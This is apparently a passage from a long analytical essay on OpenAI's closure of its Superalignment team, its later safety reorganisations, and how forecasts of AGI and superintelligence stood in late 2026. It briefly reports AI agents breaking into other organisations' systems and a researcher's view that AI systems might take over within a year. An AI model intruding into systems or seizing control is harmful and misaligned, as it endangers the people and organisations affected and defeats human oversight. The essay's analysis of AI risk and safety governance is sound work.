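| OpenAI put products first | Nothing | Rushed safety tests and more departures by safety staff |
| OpenAI moved the work to a better place | Nothing | The same people carry on the same research in other groups |
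| The team lost its protector in November 2023 | Nothing | The team's position worsens from then on, and other teams without a powerful sponsor close too |

The last three can all be true at once, and probably are to some degree.

### Had OpenAI changed its forecast?

Five days after Leike explained his resignation, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered whether the team had simply become obsolete. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) imagined that OpenAI had learned it could never build a system smart enough to threaten the world, or had already found out how to make one safe. In either case, the team leaders' complaints would have been an attempt to stay relevant. He rejected this explanation because Leike, who co-invented RLHF, and Sutskever, who co-created GPT-2, could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, even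 at OpenAI.

Neither Leike nor Sutskever seems to have stopped expecting superintelligence. Leike ended his thread by telling his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI", Fortune reported, and went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. On 19 June 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, a company he founded with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) quoted the founders' statement that superintelligence was "our sole focus". They also promised to keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, which sounds like a comment on OpenAI.

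Others who left that year also thought powerful AI was near. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness until October, expected that within a few years dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing a catastrophe. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he also thought it likely that "in the coming years (not decades)" AI could make it easy to provide people with a comfortable early retirement, if governments shared out the gains.

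These remarks are weaker evidence than they look. None of them gives a year for superintelligence, and Sutskever could sensibly have started his company whether he expected it in 2028 or 2040. The people who resign over the dangers of AGI are also the ones most convinced that it is close. A researcher who thought it was 40 years away would have had little reason to protest, and reporters would probably not have sought their views. The remarks do show that Sutskever and Leike, who wrote the July forecast, still expected superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence about Altman and Brockman, who had signed the May statement and stayed.

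The best evidence on those two is what the company did next. On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had begun training its next frontier model, which it expected to bring "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI". A company with products to sell has obvious reasons to write that, but it also has to pay for the training. Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, gives a further hint. He wrote that no leading lab was ready for AGI and doubted that OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. Some prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, put AGI decades away, but nothing suggests that Altman had adopted their view, and OpenAI has since given a date for automating much of its own research. A changed forecast is the least likely of the four explanations.

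### Products first

Salib himself concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He argued that OpenAI had the best models to study and was the best place from which to raise an alarm, so safety researchers would leave only if the company had abandoned the work. That inference is too strong. Leike joined another leading lab within weeks, Sutskever had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, and Brundage, who still recommended OpenAI as an employer, left mostly because he wanted independence and more freedom to publish.

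The explanation doesn't need Salib's argument, though, because the other evidence fits it well. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in the same week that the team's leaders resigned. Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the claim remains an allegation.

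OpenAI does sometimes make sacrifices for safety. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold OpenAI called critical. But that danger came from a system that already existed, while the Superalignment team was meant to study systems several models away.

The body that OpenAI set up after the closure had the same emphasis. Eleven days after Leike's posts, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior staff joined them, including Pachocki and John Schulman, then head of alignment science. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the old one, but the committee's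 job was to advise the board on the company's procedures, not to do research, as the old team had.

The committee became more independent that autumn. Altman gave up his seat, as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee hears the results of safety tests before major releases and can delay a launch. It had already reviewed the tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The committee still existed in October 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed a public letter to it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They suspected that OpenAI had punished them for working closely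 with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied that raising concerns had played any part.

A board committee that can stop a release is a real safeguard, and the Superalignment team never had that power. But if no one knows how to align a system much smarter than people, the committee can only keep blocking its release.

OpenAI can fairly answer that the sooner one expects superintelligence, the fewer models there are between the current one and the dangerous one, so work on the next model is increasingly work on superintelligence. But that answer depends on the methods working, and Burns and his colleagues had found that the standard method would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

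### A better place for the work

OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the change started before the resignations. It may also have helped to cause them, since Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for a long time before he reached a "breaking point".

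Spreading safety staff across a company is a respectable idea. Several safety experts told a columnist at The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create "an us-versus-them dynamic". Google and Meta had also spread out their safety staff, with the same justification. Critics replied that only a dedicated team gets a proper budget and a say in executive decisions. The columnist also doubted that the new structure would give safety enough priority, because it appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

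If OpenAI was right, the researchers should have carried on. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But Goldman's list of people who had left by late August includes Burns, who led the weak-to-strong paper; Kirchner, who led the work on checkable mathematics; and Schulman, whose alignment group was an obvious place for the rest to go. The merger did not go to plan, since it lost these three within about three months.

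OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. When Brundage left in October 2024, it split up his AGI Readiness team. Early in 2026 it closed its seven-person Mission Alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That July, it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research vice-president, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this but did not dispute that senior staff in different teams now handled the separate risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic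 model risks* (2026).

| When | Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling superintelligence | Staff moved to other research groups |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Economists joined the chief economist, the rest went to other teams |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Seven people moved, and the leader became "chief futurist" |
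| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Aligning and testing current models | Moved under the vice-president for research and safety |
| July 2026 (disputed) | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Responsibility split by subject |

Not all five of these were abandoned safety efforts. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a "support function", so despite its name the group wasn't doing alignment research. Safety Systems changed its boss but did not close. The Next Web also made a decent case for splitting up a central risk team, where warnings can get filed instead of acted on. Still, OpenAI would hardly have needed to merge safety into research again two years later if the 2024 merger had been a considered design that worked.

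Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, a mechanism that the timeline forecast in July 2023 seems to require. So in 2026 OpenAI was breaking up or rearranging safety teams while taking fast progress more seriously. If closing such teams meant that OpenAI believed the forecast less, closures should have become rarer as its expected timeline shortened, and they didn't.

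### The missing protector

Kokotajlo thought the failed attempt to dismiss Altman was decisive. He told Goldman that three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats, which "sort of sealed the deal", though he admitted he had not seen what went on behind the scenes. His account fits the worsening compute shortage that most of Kahn's sources described.

But Kokotajlo was worried about the company's culture before the board fight, and the reorganisations continued for more than two years after it, affecting teams that had nothing to do with Sutskever. A lasting preference for work on current products explains more of what happened, though the loss of Sutskever's influence mostly explains the timing.

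### How much the closure should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer in early May 2024 is 70% sure that OpenAI's leaders really believed superintelligence could arrive by about 2030. The other 30% covers leaders who had changed their minds and leaders who had never meant it. Suppose also that leaders who believed it would close the team with a probability of 30%, and leaders who didn't would close it with a probability of 40%. All three numbers are only illustrative. After the closure, the observer's probability is:

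(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.33 ≈ 64%

Of 100 such companies, 70 would believe the forecast, and 21 of those would close the team. Of the 30 that didn't believe it, 12 would close theirs. Believers would make 21 of the 33 closures.

The estimate falls by only six points because 30% and 40% are close together, and there are good reasons to keep them close. Leaders who expect superintelligence soon may also want every chip for the race to build it. Kokotajlo thought that people at AI companies naturally conclude that their own company winning is good for humanity. Sceptical leaders might well keep a team of 25 that uses 1% or 2% of their compute and helps with recruitment.

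| Chance of closure if the leaders believed the forecast | Chance if they didn't | Belief after the closure (70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 64% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |
| 30% | 100% | 41% |
| 40% | 30% | 76% |

Even if every company that doubted the forecast were certain to close the team, the estimate would fall only to 41%. In the last row, the race for chips has the stronger effect, so the closure becomes weak evidence that the leaders believed the forecast.

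The closure has an even smaller effect on how likely the forecast is to be right, since OpenAI's leaders could be sincere and wrong. The observer might put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 15% if sure that the leaders believed the forecast, and at 8% if sure that they didn't. The closure would then lower the observer's overall estimate from 12.9% to about 12.5%.

### Pledges that depend on a forecast

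The closure is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Suppose the same 70% is now the starting probability that OpenAI would put an expensive long-term safety project ahead of its products when the two competed for resources. A company with that priority might still close the team after ten months and refuse its requests for compute, perhaps because it was moving the team's work and the compute somewhere better, but this would be unusual, say 10% likely. For a company without that priority, 50% seems reasonable. The 70% then falls to about 32%. A reader who finds OpenAI's account of the merger convincing could raise the 10% to 30%, which would give 58%. So OpenAI and its critics really disagree about how likely a company with that priority would be to act this way.

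Promises of this kind are fragile at companies generally, because a company gets goodwill and recruits on the day it makes the promise but bears the costs over the following years. Salib thought the team was partly meant to show that OpenAI took danger seriously, and it had served that purpose as soon as OpenAI announced it. OpenAI can also use the forecast as an excuse whichever way it turns out, because the work is less urgent if superintelligence seems further off, and if it seems closer, competitors are closer too and the chips are more useful for other work.

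Dropping the date wouldn't solve this. Brundage used to argue that forecasting wasn't a priority, because many of the right policies hardly depend on the exact timeline. By 2024 he had changed his mind, because he thought most policymakers would not act unless the problem looked urgent. He also pointed out that companies cut corners partly because they can't verify each other's promises and assume rivals will break theirs. An unverifiable pledge is therefore of little use even to a competitor who would like to match it.

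OpenAI's newest commitments are easier to check. In November 2026 it agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, training data and internal discussions, and some of their findings will be public. If OpenAI withdraws that access, the evaluators will know at once, whereas the Superalignment team couldn't tell whether the company was behind on its 20% compute pledge. But according to ITPro, the evaluators will examine models and safeguards, not measure how much compute OpenAI devotes to aligning future systems.

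## How do the dates look at the end of 2026?

AI's progress since 2023 is much better evidence about OpenAI's dates than what the company did with its safety teams. By December 2026, AI systems did not yet exceed experts in most domains, but they had improved so fast that the ten-year statement looks more plausible than when the founders wrote it. The statement that superintelligence could arrive this decade has only three or four years left. Whether superintelligence could arrive by then depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development, and AI companies began releasing detailed evidence on that only in autumn 2026.

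### Longer tasks and exhausted tests

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its success rate at 50%.

METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4's horizon as about three and a half minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Twelve hours is about 200 times GPT-4's horizon after just under three years, which means the horizon doubled every four to five months. In January Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but seven weeks later she thought this was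 much too conservative.

She did not take the twelve hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and its staff estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 also completed so many of the tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later put a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure times above 16 hours.

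Two re-analyses help show which parts of the trend to trust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was in that easier range, so the 24-fold growth from 30 minutes to twelve hours is more informative than the full 200-fold growth since GPT-4.

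Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 points, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so both rates imply a doubling about every four months. But the index doesn't show where a human expert would score.

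Some tests no longer distinguish between the best models. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score depended on supporting software that other developers can't use. With the test's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. The organisers also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

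METR tried to get round this problem by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that depends on judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Training them to choose a research direction is much harder, because success is ill-defined and may take months to show.

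OpenAI's newest model shows the same imbalance. When the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", but the ten-year statement requires most domains. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most users' feedback was negative because the model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what they wanted. Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI's robotics work was still partly at the research stage, so the gap is wider if "most domains" includes manual work.

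### How AI does on real work

Benchmarks consist of tasks defined clearly enough to mark. AI agents have much lower success rates on the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

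In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He calculated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which was about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap was widening.

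OpenAI's four success rates are enough for a rough check of his argument. Assume, as METR does, that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(length)

Here p is the success rate, and the two task lengths determine the constants a and b for each month. Using the middle of each range on this scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives the following task lengths.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Time to double at that pace |
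|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | Five months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times | A year and a half |

The agents got much better at succeeding half the time and only slightly better at succeeding reliably. The 50% row suggests that real work roughly follows METR's trend, while the 80% row supports Naam's view. The 80% row is less certain because its figures lie well outside the range of the data, although it matches Naam's 16 minutes.

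Part of the gap between benchmarks and work also arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, only a three- or fourfold gap remains, or about two doublings. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, its figures understate the progress.

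The outlook for May 2033 depends almost entirely on which row's trend continues. If the 80% length keeps doubling every year and a half, agents will reliably do tasks of about five hours by then, far short of an expert's skill. If the 50% length keeps doubling every five months, they will succeed half the time on projects that take a person about 60 years. Neither extrapolation is very trustworthy over almost seven years. But ruling out expert-level AI by 2033 requires arguing that progress will soon slow sharply, or that reliability will keep lagging this far behind.

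### The output of a large corporation

The ten-year statement also requires AI to match the productive activity of one of the largest corporations. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and had reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Salkunrakentaja (2026), a Finnish investment site. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the annual rate near $70 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. The largest corporations take in several hundred billion dollars a year, so AI companies could collectively match one quite soon.

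Revenue measures what customers pay, though, not how much work the AI does. Todd thinks prices are probably below the value customers get, because cheap open-source models force them down. The revenue figures also don't separate work the AI does alone from work that people do faster with its help. OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, so its customers were not paying the full cost of what they used.

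User numbers don't settle the question either. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in early 2026. If it saved each of them five minutes a week, the total would equal the working time of about 1.7 million full-time employees, close to the workforce of the largest private employers. So AI may already have passed the founders' threshold without anyone noticing if they meant all AI systems combined, but nothing is close if they meant a single system running something like a company. Altman said in Delhi in February 2026 that a sufficiently advanced system could do the job of a large company's chief executive. That would be a clearer test than the 2023 wording, but he was describing a future system.

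Measurements of productivity vary widely, even among people who use the best models every day. Anthropic's staff reported that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as well as 100 without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. The two surveys covered different companies and models, but the results differ mostly because people claim a big multiple more easily than they give up colleagues.

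Counts of AI activity are even less useful as a measure of output. OpenAI's agents went from doing half a working day of work per researcher per day to 5.7 working days, counting eight hours of continuous running as one working day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that such figures don't by themselves show faster scientific progress, and that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

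### AI doing AI research

OpenAI's forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, as Altman described in February 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

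The November figures make the intern less impressive, since a 35% success rate on a day's work is lower than most managers would expect. People still matter most for ideas. Researchers told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, and those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with the agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he still had better judgment than the agents about which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

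Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Todd extrapolated the data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But half a year of data can support many other extrapolations, and the 26% that Claude leads is presumably the easiest part of the research.

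All this matters to the forecast only if it makes better models arrive sooner. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of the speed of its research. Two months later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. After spending eleven weeks at the company, looking at internal data and holding about 15 interviews, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

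The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimated that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it by October. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

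The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

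Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would have given others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable excuse, but it leaves the public with the weaker evidence. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

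The public half depends on how METR did the analysis. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions and fell to 1.4 when it included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam's simpler explanation is that Anthropic was behind and caught up, which looks like acceleration on a chart of one company. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so both findings can be true if the money went on staff, data or experiments.

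Even a real doubling in the pace of progress doesn't give a date for superintelligence. The Epoch index rose by 41 points from GPT-4 to Astra. At 14 points a year it would rise by another 57 by the end of 2030, and at twice that rate by 114. Nobody knows what score a superintelligence would have, just as nobody knew in 2023 what test loss it would have. People who hope or fear that it will arrive by 2030 are therefore relying on the speed-up continuing to grow, from 2 times to 4 and then 10. METR called this a significant risk, and said that AI so far speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role.

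Naam thinks the fast forecasts assume agents that don't exist. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. That error amounts to fewer than seven doublings of task length. If each doubling takes four months, the scenario would be delayed by a little over two years, and superintelligence could still arrive by 2030. If each takes a year and a half, as in the 80% row of the table, the delay would be about ten years. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether automating research requires reliable agents or only many inexpensive attempts and a good way of checking them. Most of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, so they evidently find unreliable agents useful.

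Security incidents can also slow AI development, which forecasters in 2023 had little reason to consider. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, leading OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training and testing. They may have to do so again.

### OpenAI's later dates

OpenAI's leaders have kept giving dates for superintelligence since 2023, usually with a different hedge each time.

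| When | Who | Claim | Hedge | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Possible; may take longer | 2030 to 2035, for 2,000 to 4,000 days |
| October 2025 | Pachocki | Superintelligence in "less than a decade" | Possible | Before October 2035 |
| December 2025 | Altman | OpenAI builds superintelligence "in ten more years" | "Almost certain" | December 2035 |
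| February 2026 | Altman, in Delhi | First versions of true superintelligence in a couple of years | Perhaps; he may be wrong | About early 2028 |

The last two dates are only ten weeks apart. The December date comes from OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman's essay for the company's anniversary, and the February one from the speech that Salkunrakentaja reported. In that speech Altman also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He acknowledged that this was an extraordinary claim but didn't say how anyone would measure it.

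OpenAI's forecast can be read as having come much nearer, although a sceptic can easily see a deadline that stays about ten years away. The latest date was about 2030 in July 2023, 2033 by December 2023 and 2035 in December 2025. But Leike and Sutskever said only that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, while Altman called it almost certain by 2035. If "almost certain" means 95% and arrival is equally likely in each of the ten years, the chance that it comes in the first five is about 48%. If instead the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same until it arrives, the figure is 78%. So unless Altman thought arrival much likelier after 2030 than before, his forecast implies about even odds or better that superintelligence arrives by 2030.

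Altman's most recent remarks point the same way, but he gave no date. On 30 November 2026, in the post about limits on superintelligence that NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that "soon" society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The next day he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe and that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The conference was a sales event for Amazon, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and Altman didn't say whether the next models would count as a superintelligence.

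OpenAI has changed its definition of superintelligence. In 2023 it described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI. An April 2026 policy paper defined it as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI also wrote that the transition to superintelligence was already underway.

The new definition is easier to test, because one can compare a person working with an AI system against the AI system working alone. It also seems easier to meet. If both use the same model, the system passes as soon as the person's help stops adding anything, which could happen when AI is only somewhat better than people. The test is easier still if the person has an older or weaker assistant. But if "outperforming" applies to every kind of intellectual work, the definition is stricter than the loose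 wording of 2023. It doesn't specify how many domains count, which also made the ten-year statement hard to score.

OpenAI's leaders are also using "AGI" more loosely. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, "and I think it might be about this model". In April he had told Kantrowitz only that text models were "going to go to AGI". At the time of the Astra launch, agents at OpenAI still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. That makes his claim hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that lowers its standard for AGI can also announce superintelligence earlier, so its definitions matter as much as its dates.

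### What outside forecasters expect now

The METR report made many forecasters bring their dates forward. Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project published an update that distinguishes an AI system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every task a person does on a computer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz called the project's new dates somewhat too early. He put the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

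Larger groups of forecasters expect all this much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI would reach the founders' "most domains" sooner. The survey also took place before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

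In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a weak form of AGI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In mid-2023, the medians were January 2026 and October 2031. Despite three years of rapid progress, the first date moved more than two years later and the second moved one year later. AI got better at nearly everything in that time, but specific requirements, such as passing a long Turing test, proved harder to meet, or to show that a system had met, than users had expected.

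The largest survey of AI researchers, by AI Impacts, is out of date, although journalists still cite it. Salkunrakentaja compared Altman's Delhi forecast with the survey's estimate of a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at most tasks by the end of the decade. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model and could do software tasks that take a person a few minutes.

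Forecasts for something like expert-level AI now range from 2027 to 2050, a spread that has hardly narrowed since 2023. Much of the disagreement is still about what the system would have to do. The rest is about acceleration, and Mowshowitz points out that small differences in how fast progress speeds up greatly change when a milestone arrives. If annual progress doubles each year, five years bring 31 times the first year's progress, compared with about 7 times if it grows by 20% a year.
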